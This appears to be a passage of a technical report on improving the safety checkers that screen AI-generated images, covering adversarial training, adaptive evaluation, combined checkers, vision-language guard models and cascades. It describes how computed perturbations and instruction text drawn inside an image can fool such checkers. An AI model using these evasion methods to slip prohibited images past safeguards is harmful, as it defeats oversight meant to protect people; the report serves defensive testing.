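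Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the ban on abuse material is subject to a "without right" defence under national law. This defence might protect some authorised testing, but whether it does depends on the country, so a provider operating across the EU cannot assume that a test permitted in one member state is lawful in another. The IWF reports that AI-generated abuse imagery is not yet illegal in every member state. A proposed directive would change that by criminalising its production and distribution.

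### US law

US law gives testers less protection than the UK's scheme is meant to. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in a *New York Times* article that the law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this deters companies from thorough testing. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes the passage. Pfefferkorn called for congressional hearings in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

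Stanford researchers have recommended that Congress create a safe harbour that would protect companies from prosecution when they test their models responsibly. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Arkansas has made an exception in its own law, but a state cannot protect a tester from federal charges. A letter from the Justice Department setting out when it would not prosecute could be a quicker, though weaker, alternative. A badly drafted safe harbour could give offenders an excuse, so it would need to specify who may test, how they must store the results and when they must delete them.

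Congress has focused on people who make or share the images and on companies that host them. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Several other bills were still pending in mid-2026. In May, LegiList listed the ENFORCE Act, on penalties for child exploitation offences, and the DEFIANCE Act, on fake intimate images, as "held at the desk". In June, senators proposed adding the DEFIANCE Act and the STOP CSAM Act to the annual defence bill, according to MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026). The STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue companies that host abuse material. Greater liability gives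 companies more reason to find failures in their checkers, but it does not legalize testing with the images those checkers are meant to block.

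## Retraining and combining checkers

An audit usually finds some misses that the operator can fix by adding a category or changing a threshold. The rest need more work, such as new training images, training on attacked images or a second checker. Each remedy suits a different cause, so the operator should first sort the misses by cause, leaving out any child sexual abuse imagery.

### Adding generated and stylised images

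If a checker misses paintings, sketches or grids because it was trained on photographs, the simplest remedy is to retrain it on labelled images from the operator's own generator. The new images should include both prohibited and permitted content in every style. All images from one prompt should go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the checker can score well on the test using memorized scenes.

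Qu and colleagues tried this with PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA that they fine-tuned on 80% of UnsafeBench, keeping the other 20% for testing. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. For comparison, they also trained two simpler CLIP-based classifiers on the same images. The table gives F1 scores on the test split and on five outside datasets.

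| Model | Test split | SMID | MultiHeaded's images | NudeNet's images | Self-harm | Violent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.557 | 0.675 | 0.986 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
| CLIP with trained heads | 0.859 | 0.365 | 0.654 | 0.954 | 0.801 | 0.740 |
| CLIP with learned prompts | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.931 |
| GPT-4V | 0.717 | 0.532 | 0.577 | 0.991 | 0.924 | 0.921 |

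LLaVA scored only 0.549 on the whole of UnsafeBench before fine-tuning. Part of the gain from fine-tuning comes from learning how one team of labellers applied its definitions. An operator would want this if the labels followed its own policy, but that part of the gain may not carry over to someone else's policy.

Qu and colleagues report an average F1 on the outside data of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V. They do not explain why the five scores in their table instead average 0.815 for PerspectiveVision and 0.789 for GPT-4V.

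A bigger problem is that the last three datasets, as the paper describes them, contain only prohibited images. A checker cannot raise a false alarm on such a set, so one that blocked everything would get a perfect score. PerspectiveVision beat GPT-4V on both of the other sets, which are more informative, but its scores of 0.557 and 0.675 are far below its 0.844 on the test split.

PerspectiveVision had the highest score on MultiHeaded's generated images. Qu and colleagues credit this to the generated images in its training data, which is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second copy without those images.

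The CLIP classifier with trained heads did best on the test split and worst on four of the five outside sets. An operator should therefore test a retrained checker on images from another source before deploying it.

### Adding hard negatives

A hard negative is a permitted image that looks like a prohibited one. Examples include photographs of surgery, museum nudes and swimwear advertisements. Training on hard negatives mainly reduces false alarms. It can also reduce misses, because a checker that gives these images lower scores can use a lower threshold.

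**Example – room for a lower threshold**

A checker has 85% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and most of its false alarms are pictures of swimwear. After retraining with permitted swimwear pictures, its false positive rate falls to 0.5%. The operator then lowers the threshold until the false positive rate is back at 2%, which raises recall to 91%.

UnsafeBench's safe images, many of them borderline, are a good source of hard negatives. Qu and colleagues also reused each prohibited image as a negative by pairing it with a policy that listed only categories the image did not violate and setting the correct answer to "safe". This taught the model to apply the policy it was given instead of linking an image to a fixed answer.

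Hard negatives are close to the edge of the policy, where labellers disagree most. In *VModA*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2025) report inconsistent and controversial labels in public datasets of sexual and other unsafe images. They relabelled those images and sent corrections to the maintainers. An operator that adds public data should first check a sample of the labels against its own policy.

### Training on adversarial examples

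Training a checker on more varied images may not stop an attacker who computes a perturbation. Adversarial training targets the misses that such perturbations cause, and it matters most for services that check uploads.

The method solves a min-max problem, with one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The symbols are the same as in the formula for an attack. Training runs as two loops:

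1. **The inner loop** keeps the checker's parameters θ fixed and searches for the change δ that makes the loss on each training image as large as possible. Developers usually run several steps of PGD.
2. **The outer loop** keeps the altered images fixed and adjusts the parameters to make the loss on them smaller.

The program then computes new perturbations, because the old ones may not work on the updated checker. With ten inner steps, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so training requires roughly eleven times as much computation.

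Operators can avoid most of this cost by using an encoder that somebody else has already trained. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made CLIP's image encoder harder to fool with two passes through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This took about 0.2% of the computation that went into the original CLIP. Their method, called FARE, does not use the labels. Its inner loop looks for the change that moves an image's embedding furthest from the one the original CLIP gave the unaltered image:

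maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ is the new encoder and φ₀ is the original. The outer loop reduces the distance between their embeddings. Since the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, existing classifiers can use the new encoder without retraining.

In principle, an operator could put such an encoder into the Stable Diffusion checker and keep the stored concepts. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small change in an image's embedding causes only a small change in its similarity to any text. But the checker's special-care adjustment is only 0.01, so even a small change in similarity could matter, and the operator would need to choose the thresholds again.

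### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images. The table shows average accuracy on 13 image classification tests, covering subjects such as cars, flowers and pets.

| Image encoder | Unaltered | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
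| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Training against larger changes gave more protection but lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 percentage points instead of 6. One likely reason is that the encoder learns to ignore fine patterns that are easy to alter but also help with classification.

The loss in performance from adversarial training depends on the task. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) reports that the performance of detectors of AI-generated images collapsed under adversarial training. Croce and colleagues found a much smaller loss for sexual content. Their detector compares an image with 1,500 labelled reference images, divided equally into neutral, "sexy" and pornographic, and gives it the label of the closest one. The attacker knew the encoder but not the reference images, and could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

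With ordinary CLIP, the detector recognised 91.6% of unaltered pornographic images but only 4.2% of altered ones. With an encoder trained by FARE, it recognised 92.2% of unaltered images and 75.0% of altered ones. It classed another 6.4% of the altered images as "sexy", the intermediate class, and 18.6% as neutral. An operator that blocked or reviewed everything in the "sexy" class would therefore pass only the 18.6%.

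In a version of the test without the middle class, the robust encoder raised the false positive rate from 4.6% with ordinary CLIP to 7.8%. On a service with 990,000 permitted images a day, about 32,000 more would be wrongly blocked. That is a large increase for a service that takes only prompts, but an upload platform with persistent attackers might accept it.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) tries to improve the trade-off by using better text to guide the training, because earlier methods that relied on class names tended to overfit to them.

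### Were the attacks on PerspectiveVision strong enough?

Qu and colleagues report that PerspectiveVision was far more robust than the original LLaVA, although they did not use adversarial training. The table gives PerspectiveVision's robust accuracy under changes of up to 0.01 per colour value.

| Images | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench test split | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.926 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
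| MultiHeaded's generated images | 0.966 | 0.912 | 0.886 | 0.884 | 0.912 |

The averages again include random noise, but this time excluding it makes little difference (0.941 and 0.894). The original LLaVA scored less than 0.47 under DeepFool.

There is good reason to doubt that these attacks were strong enough. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, which LLaVA's developers keep frozen during training. Qu and colleagues followed the same training set-up, so PerspectiveVision probably still has the ordinary CLIP encoder, which other researchers have fooled easily.

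Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the same version of LLaVA with changes of up to 2/255, or about 0.008, which is below Qu and colleagues' limit. They tried to make the model output each of six chosen sentences on 25 images, and succeeded all 150 times. Their attack ran for 10,000 steps, and they warn that it was much less successful with 500. The UnsafeBench attacks ran for at most 100 steps.

PerspectiveVision has a fine-tuned language model, so this result doesn't prove that a longer attack would defeat it. But making a model change "unsafe" to "safe" should usually be easier than making it repeat a whole sentence. Fine-tuning may also have made the model's answers more confident, which can leave very small gradients for an attack to use. The scores of 0.952 and 0.912 therefore show resistance to short runs of three standard attacks, but they don't show how robust the checker is against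 a determined attacker.

### Adaptive evaluation

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies how a defence works and redesigns the attack to defeat it. A defence can stop every standard attack and still fail this test, as several stateful defences against repeated queries did.

AEROBLADE detects AI-generated images by measuring how well a diffusion model can reconstruct a given image. According to *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, earlier researchers had tested it with perturbations computed on a different kind of network. That test did not show whether an attacker could manipulate the reconstruction measurement, which is the first thing an adaptive attacker would try.

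An auditor can test a retrained checker in this way:

1. Increase the number of attack steps until the success rate stops rising.
2. Increase the limit on the change until robust accuracy reaches zero. If it never does, the attack probably contains a mistake.
3. Try a black-box attack that uses no gradients. If it works better than the white-box attack, the gradients are misleading.
4. Change the attack's goal to suit the defence. For a vision-language model, target the words that give the verdict. For a pair of checkers, target both at once.
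5. Include any resizing, compression or blurring that the service applies before the check.

Croce and colleagues ran the first three checks on their robust encoders, so their figures are more credible than those for PerspectiveVision. To save computation, the auditor can start with a fast attack and run a slower one only on images that the fast one fails on, as Schlarmann and colleagues did.

Operators should also ask vendors for these details. No test can establish that a defence will stop attacks nobody has tried yet. This limit applies to *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (2025), which introduces a defence trained on paired prompts and images and concludes that it "can successfully prevent" prohibited images even under adversarial attack.

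### Combining checkers

A second checker can fill a gap in coverage, as when researchers pair Q16 with NudeNet. It can also catch images that the first checker should have blocked but didn't. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

**Example – two checkers that each miss 10%**

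Two checkers might each miss 100 of 1,000 prohibited images. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of the 100 images that the first missed, so 10 images (1%) pass both. If the second misses 60% of those 100, 60 images (6%) pass both. Adding the second checker cuts misses by 90% in the first case but only 40% in the second.

An operator should therefore choose a second checker by testing candidates on the images that its current one misses. The best choice may not be the candidate with the highest overall recall. A candidate that misses 20% of all prohibited images but only 30% of those the first checker misses would give a joint miss rate of 3%, half the joint rate with the more accurate checker in the example.

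In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in standard mode, the prompt checks missed 22.8% of all the prohibited images and 31% of those that the output checker missed. In thinking mode, the figures were 52% and 54%. The two layers' errors were therefore close to independent, probably because the prompt checks examine words and the output checker examines pictures.

UnsafeBench is less helpful here because its 58 hateful images that passed both Q16 and GPT-4V can't be used to work out the overlap. GPT-4V missed only about 23 of the 160 images labelled as hateful, so the 58 must come from a larger set.

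### Why shared encoders make errors overlap

Many checkers start from a CLIP embedding, so they share its gaps. If CLIP leaves a small weapon or a hidden symbol out of the embedding, every classifier that uses the same encoder loses that information, and training on different labels cannot restore it. Running one checker on several tiles of an image has a similar limit, since all the tiles go through the same model.

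An attack on one model can also work on another for the same reason. Schlarmann and colleagues computed perturbations on OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model that uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model. The altered images cut the quality score of LLaVA's captions from 115.5 to 25.5. The same images had little effect on LLaVA when it used a robust encoder, but the attack had not been designed for that encoder.

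Using different encoders helps against accidental misses but may not stop an attacker who targets all of them together. Croce and colleagues tested a system that joins the embeddings of three encoders, two of them versions of CLIP. It recognised 95.6% of unaltered pornographic images but only 5.4% of altered ones, hardly better than CLIP alone. *RAID* describes perturbations optimised against seven detectors of AI-generated images at once, which also reduced the performance of every other detector tested.

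Pairing an ordinary checker with a robust one looks more promising. LAION's detector recognised 99.6% of unaltered pornographic images. That rate fell to 28.2% when the attacker knew only the detector's encoder, and to zero when the attacker also knew the classifier built on top. Croce and colleagues combined the detector with their robust encoder and report that the pair recognised 99.8% of unaltered images and 91.0% of images under attack. An operator should repeat the test with a perturbation computed against both the detector and the robust encoder before relying on the 91.0%.

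### How false positives add up

The combined system also blocked 10.4% of permitted images, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector alone and 7.8% for the robust encoder alone. If a system blocks an image whenever either checker flags it, its false positive rate should be no higher than the sum of the separate rates, which is 9.6% here. The combined rate is slightly higher than that, so Croce and colleagues' system must have used a different rule.

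The table compares two rules for combining two checkers that each miss 10% of prohibited images and wrongly flag 2% of permitted ones. "Overlap" means that each checker repeats 60% of the other's misses and 60% of its false flags.

| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, overlap | False positives, independent | False positives, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags | 1% | 6% | 3.96% | 2.8% |
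| Block only if both flag | 19% | 14% | 0.04% | 1.2% |

Requiring both checkers to flag an image is a poor rule for blocking but could be useful for account suspensions, where a mistake does more harm. An operator can also block an image if both checkers flag it, and send it to a reviewer or a slower model with a written policy if only one does.

A pair should also be compared with a single checker at the same false positive rate. A single checker that missed only 4% of prohibited images at a false positive rate of 2.8% would take less computation and do better than the overlapping pair in the table, which misses 6%.

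### Reading the diffusion model's internal signals

A check inside the generator uses different information than an output checker does, so their errors may overlap less than those of two output checkers. It can also stop the generator before it finishes a prohibited image. Only an operator that runs the model itself can add such a check.

At each step, the noisy latent z is a weighted sum of a clean latent z₀ and noise:

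z = √a × z₀ + √(1 − a) × noise

The weight a is known and rises towards 1 as the image becomes clearer. The network predicts the noise, so a program can rearrange the equation to estimate the clean latent:

estimated z₀ = (z − √(1 − a) × predicted noise) / √a

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) notes that images largely keep the characteristics set in the early denoising steps, even if the prompt changes later. Its detector therefore uses the network's internal features from those steps.

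Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results in *Seeing It Before It Happens*. They trained a small classifier on the noise that Stable Diffusion v1.5 predicted at step 5 of 50. Its accuracy averaged 92.45% across tests with ordinary harmful prompts and adversarial ones. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts, however, it had to flag an average of 16.78% of the harmless ones, and 26.12% in the test with ordinary harmful prompts, and most services could not block images at either rate.

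Even the accuracy figure probably overstates how well the classifier predicts prohibited images, because Yang and colleagues labelled prompts rather than images. All their harmful prompts came from I2P or attacks based on it, and all their harmless ones were captions of ordinary photographs. If 36.3% of the I2P prompts were harmless, as the relabelling for *JailbreakDiffBench* suggested, a perfect detector of prohibited images would agree with only about 82% of the labels in the test with ordinary harmful prompts. The classifier agreed with 90.96%, so it may partly have learned to tell the two collections of prompts apart. Hard negatives, such as harmless prompts about surgery or swimwear, would have tested this.

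The comparison is also narrow because the seven rival detectors checked only the prompts, so the study does not show whether the method beats an output checker. The adversarial prompts came from attacks on other safeguards, whereas an adaptive attack would target this classifier too. The tests covered only Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1. *FlowGuard* (2026) aims to work across different diffusion models, and names heavy noise in the early steps and differences between models' latents as the main obstacles.

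An internal check can also inherit an output checker's mistakes. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from the estimated clean latent, the score that two ordinary checkers would give the decoded picture. This avoids decoding the image during training, but if both checkers miss hidden symbols, the network can't learn to detect them.

A service could use internal signals to edit an image instead of blocking it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, propose finding the part of a picture that matches a harmful concept and changing only that part. The user then gets no refusal to learn from, and a false alarm spoils only part of the picture. But users can still see whether the picture shows what they asked for, so anyone who keeps trying will know when an attempt has worked.

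For now, an internal check is best used to stop obvious cases early and save computation, while the output checker still examines every finished image. To measure how much the internal check adds, the operator can let the generator finish a sample of the images the check would have stopped, have people label them, and count the unsafe ones that the output checker misses.

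## Multimodal models as judges of generated images

Retraining a checker requires new labelled images, which an operator may not have when its policy changes. A vision-language model can instead work from the new written policy immediately. Developers call models trained for this job guard models.

### From a written policy to a decision

A guard model handles a generated image in roughly these steps:

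1. The program sends the model the image, the policy and instructions on how to answer.
2. An image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, which the language model processes together with those of the words.
3. The language model computes a probability for each possible next word. The program reads the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe".
4. If the answer is "unsafe", the model names the rule that the image breaks.

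The two probabilities give the operator a score to compare with a threshold:

score = P(unsafe) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.54 and "safe" 0.06, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.90.

This design lets operators write a rule for anything they can describe, such as forged identity documents. A rule can also depend on context, for example by prohibiting nudity except in medical illustrations, an exception that a checker with a single nudity score cannot make. Reviewers can use the name of the broken rule to know what to look for, and operators can use it to count mistakes by rule.

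Some guard models also write out their reasoning. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the technology company Ant Group that can go through a policy rule by rule, marking each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable. Such an explanation doesn't prove how the model reached its answer. The developers noticed that once SingGuard had given an answer in its first word, its reasoning might simply defend that answer, so they excluded that word from one stage of training.

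Separating the description from the verdict can also reduce this problem. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that records the facts of a case without seeing the rules, and only then applies the rules. The model judges requests and text answers in a chat assistant, but an image checker could work in the same order. It can also return "review" when a decisive fact is missing, which would suit an image whose context is unclear.

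### Four guard models on the same tests

Ant Group's AI Security Lab used six sets of images to compare its own SingGuard with other guard models, including Google's ShieldGemma 2, Meta's Llama Guard 4, LlavaGuard and GuardReasoner-VL. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | UnsafeBench | Pornography | Hateful Memes | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.485 | 0.849 | 0.674 | 0.663 | 0.615 | 0.672 | 0.660 |
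| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.532 | 0.727 | 0.821 | 0.763 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.708 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.578 | 0.873 | 0.659 | 0.916 | 0.671 | 0.991 | 0.781 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.842 | 0.869 | 0.868 | 0.903 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.857 |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.788 | 0.919 | 0.857 | 0.972 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.910 |

GuardReasoner-VL (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) had an advantage on two of these sets, UnsafeBench and Hateful Memes, because it was trained partly on images from them. Its training data may even include some of the images in Ant Group's test. On the other four sets, its average is 0.858, almost the same as LlavaGuard's 0.863. Ant Group also trained SingGuard on UnsafeBench images, but kept the official test images out of the training data.

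F1 does not show how often each model would block legitimate pictures. Ant Group's own benchmark is more useful for that because it has 10,697 prohibited images and 29,966 permitted ones on sensitive subjects such as medicine, art and education. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 53.0% | 8.3% |
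| GuardReasoner-VL | 72.1% | 11.5% |
| SingGuard-8B | 96.1% | 14.9% |
| LLaVAShield | 99.2% | 67.6% |

LLaVAShield, another guard model, caught nearly everything but also blocked two-thirds of the permitted images. SingGuard-8B's false-alarm rate of 14.9% would also be too high for ordinary traffic, although ordinary pictures should cause fewer false alarms than the test images. The paper's figures for the smaller SingGuard-4B on this test are probably a copying error, because they are identical to the model's figures on a multilingual text test.

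*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower UnsafeBench scores than Ant Group's test for two guard models. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.071, compared with 0.485 in Ant Group's test, and GuardReasoner-VL had 0.389, compared with 0.842. The score for ShieldGemma 2, 0.473, was closer to Ant Group's. The most likely causes are differences in the policy text, the required answer format and the way each program interpreted the answers. Before testing a guard model on its own images, an operator should reproduce one of the developer's published scores to confirm that the set-up is correct.

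### Five policies for the same images

A written policy is useful only if the model follows it even when it differs from the rules in the model's training data. Piao, Yan and colleagues built SafeEditBench to test this (*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, 2026). They took prohibited images from LlavaGuard's test set and used an image editor to change only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the resulting images, about 120 in total, under five policies. L1 permits everything, while L5 prohibits even a kiss, and 59% of the images violate it.

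The table gives accuracy for L1, where no image is prohibited, and F1 for the others, all in per cent. QwenGuard is a guard model from the LlavaGuard project, and Qwen2.5-VL is a general-purpose model.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 44.9 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 37.3 | 51.1 | 30.6 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 | 36.1 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 45.7 |
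| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 49.3 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 50.4 |

QwenGuard blocked 84% of the images even under the policy that permits everything. The low L2 scores are harder to interpret because F1 falls when a test contains few prohibited images.

Piao and colleagues made their own model, SafeGuard-VL, by training Qwen2.5-VL with rewards for following the stated policy. It avoids the losses of the other guard models but scores only about one point higher than Qwen2.5-VL. The paper's overall scores, 49.4 and 48.7, differ slightly from these plain means and are even closer together. With so few images, the gap could easily be due to chance.

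The training improved ordinary recognition much more. On UnsafeBench, a fuller version of SafeGuard-VL raised the F1 score from 41.7% to 72.2%. Qwen2.5-VL left unpleasant details out of its descriptions, so the developers had a second model restore them and trained SafeGuard-VL on the corrected captions. Before the reward stage, the F1 score was 67.0% with these captions and 53.2% without them. The SafeEditBench comparison leaves out this version, so it is unclear whether the model also became better at following a changed policy.

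Fine-tuning on one policy can make a model worse at following others. Training Qwen2.5-VL on L5 labels alone raised its score on L5 from 70.3% to 84.4% but lowered its accuracy on L1 from 47.5% to 40.7%. An operator that expects its rules to change should train the model on several versions of them.

### Scoring pairs of policies

Song and colleagues tested policy changes on a larger scale with PolicyShiftBench, which contains 2,000 questions about 265 images. Each question gives the model rules for seven kinds of content, written for settings such as a family service, a newsroom or a medical course. Nearly every image is permitted under some of these policies and prohibited under others.

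Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed nudity or a medical setting. A program then took the majority answer for each fact and applied the rules to label the image. People who answered the same questions agreed with these labels 89% of the time.

The benchmark's main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of questions about the same image, one under a policy that permits the image and one under a policy that prohibits it. A pair counts as correct only if the model answers both questions correctly.

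**Example – four policies for one image**

Two lenient policies permit a medical drawing and two strict ones prohibit it, which makes four pairs of one lenient and one strict policy. A model that blocks the drawing under both strict policies but passes it under only one lenient policy answers three of the four questions correctly. It gets both answers right in two of the four pairs, so its Policy Shift Score is 50%.

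A model that always blocks the drawing gets half the questions right and reaches an F1 score of 67%, but its Policy Shift Score is zero.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% | 0.28 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1% | 4.5% | 0.13 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 51.0% | 4.0% | 0.15 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 57.9% | 10.5% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 |
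| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% | 5.96 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% | 0.16 |

Only 51.6% of GuardReasoner-VL's answers were correct, about the same as guessing, although its F1 score looks respectable. The earlier guard models often recognised risky content but rarely changed their answer when the policy changed.

PolicyShiftGuard started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had a Policy Shift Score of only 4.8%. Its developers trained it on matched pairs in which a strict policy blocks an image and a lenient one permits it, with this penalty:

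penalty = max(0, m − [s(strict) − s(lenient)])

Here s is the model's score for blocking the image under each policy. The penalty is zero only when the strict policy's score is higher by at least the margin m. Without the penalty, the average F1 score was 59.2% instead of 76.9%, so the gain did not come simply from more training data.

The new model was still more accurate on policies like those in its training data (86.3%) than on new ones (69.9%), where Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3%. An operator with unusual rules might therefore prefer a large general model, even though it is slower.

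In Ant Group's tests, models often failed to enforce a newly added rule. When a new rule prohibited content that had been acceptable, SingGuard in its slow mode correctly flagged 57.0% of the examples, compared with 38.0% for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Before relying on a new rule, an operator should therefore test it on images that break it and on similar images that don't.

### Wording and text inside the image

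The wording of the instructions affects accuracy. GPT-4V scored between 0.61 and 0.71 across three prompts. Qu and colleagues used a majority vote of the three answers, which scored 0.709. The vote was no better than the best prompt and takes three answers per image, but it removed the risk of choosing the worst prompt.

The order of the rules may matter too. When Song and colleagues shuffled and renumbered the rules during the first stage of training, the larger model's average F1 score rose by 7.2 points, which suggests it had relied partly on each rule's position. However, its Policy Shift Score on new policies fell by 9.7 points, so shuffling alone was not enough.

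An operator can measure this sensitivity by running the model on the same labelled images with the rules in several orders and wordings, then counting the decisions that change. Any edit to the prompt should trigger the same regression test as a new version of the model.

Text inside the picture is another risk, because the language model processes any words it recognises alongside the operator's instructions. If a generated poster contains an instruction on how to classify the picture, the model might follow it. Many generators can draw readable text, so a user can try this without access to the checker.

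Ant Group's benchmark includes attacks that put text in images, but it combines them with other attacks on chat assistants, so its scores do not show how often such text would work against an output checker. An operator can test the risk with harmless content by temporarily prohibiting dogs and comparing the checker's recall on dog pictures with no sign, with a sign bearing ordinary words, and with a sign bearing words meant to influence the checker's answer.

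If recall is lower on the last group, the operator could use OCR to find images with such text and send them to a reviewer. It could also have the model check a second copy of each image with the text blurred out. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the image may help, but the operator has to test that wording as it would any other prompt.

### Weaknesses inherited from the image encoder

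A clear rule does not remove the encoder's weaknesses, such as its failures on optical illusions and under computed perturbations. Fine-tuning may not fix them either, because it can leave the encoder unchanged. He and colleagues, for example, trained only parameters added to the language part of their model and froze the encoder, as the developers of PerspectiveVision probably did.

SafeGuard-VL and PolicyShiftGuard were both built on Qwen2.5-VL, so their errors may overlap. An operator should check which model a guard was built on before using it to double-check another.

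### Delay and cost

Users wait longer when a model reasons before answering. SingGuard has a fast mode that answers directly and a slow mode that goes through the rules. Its hybrid mode answers directly when the model is confident and otherwise continues with the slow check.

| Mode | F1 on images | Accuracy after policy changes | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.906 | 72.0% | 0.43 |
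| Hybrid | 0.910 | 73.8% | 0.67 |
| Slow | 0.912 | 74.2% | 7.28 |

The slow mode takes about 17 times as long as the fast one and gains very little on images under a fixed policy. It helps slightly more when the policy changes. The hybrid mode keeps most of that gain, and its average time implies that at least 3.5% of the examples used the slow mode.

Reasoning seems to help a general-purpose model that has not learned the task, but a trained guard model may do better without it. In Song and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised the Policy Shift Score of the general-purpose Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6% to 29.8%. But PolicyShiftGuard-7B had an average F1 score of 64.6% when trained to reason, compared with 76.9% when trained to answer directly.

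Checking 1,000 images with GPT-4V costs about $20. If that price covers one answer per image, a majority vote of three prompts would cost roughly $60. Smaller guard models have since made checking much cheaper for operators with their own hardware. PolicyShiftGuard-7B checks 1,000 images one after another in 164 seconds, which would cost about 14 cents if a suitable processor rents for $3 an hour, excluding staff and idle time. GuardReasoner-VL would cost about $2.75 on the same assumption, because it writes out its reasoning.

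### Using a cheap checker first

If a judge takes a lot of compute, an operator can reserve it for doubtful images. In such a cascade, a checker that takes little compute passes images with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to the judge.

**Example – a million images**

If the cheap checker sends 3% of a million images to a judge that costs $20 per 1,000 images, judging costs $600 instead of $20,000.

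Suppose 10,000 of the million images are prohibited, and the judge has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on the images it receives.

| Cheap checker's decision | Prohibited images | Permitted images |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1,000 | 962,000 |
| Sends to the judge | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| Blocks | 6,000 | 1,000 |

The judge catches 2,700 of the 3,000 prohibited images it receives, so the cascade blocks 8,700 in total, or 87%. The cascade also blocks 2,350 permitted images, including 1,350 that the judge wrongly blocks.

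Even a perfect judge could raise the cascade's recall only to 90%, because the cheap checker has already passed 1,000 prohibited images. In general:

cascade recall = share blocked by the cheap checker + share sent to the judge × judge's recall on those images

In a cascade, the lightweight first checker may pass images that the judge was meant to catch. If the first checker covers only sexual content, it will give a picture of a stabbing a low score and pass it, even if the judge has a clear rule against violence. The operator therefore needs a first checker that covers every category, or another trigger for sending images to the judge, such as a suspicious prompt. An attacker can also bypass the judge by looking for images that the first checker confidently passes.

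GPT-4V takes 50 minutes to check 1,000 images, so checking 30,000 one after another would take 25 hours. The operator would have to run many checks at once.

The case for a cascade is weaker with a small guard model. On the same $3 assumption, PolicyShiftGuard-7B could check all million images for about $137, using two processors for a day. This would remove the 90% ceiling, but a 5% false positive rate would block 49,500 permitted images. The operator would need to set a stricter blocking threshold or send flagged images to a slower model or a reviewer.

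### Sampling the images that passed

The operator cannot identify the 1,000 prohibited images that the first checker passed from the cascade's records. Testing only the images that reached the judge would give a recall of 90%, although the full cascade catches 87% of prohibited images. To measure the difference, the operator has to separately check a random sample of the images that the first checker passed.

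**Example – a sample of 10,000**

The cheap checker in the last example passed 963,000 images, 1,000 of them prohibited, so a random sample of 10,000 passed images should contain about ten prohibited ones. If people label the whole sample and find ten, the operator can estimate with 95% confidence that the checker passed about 460 to 1,800 prohibited images.

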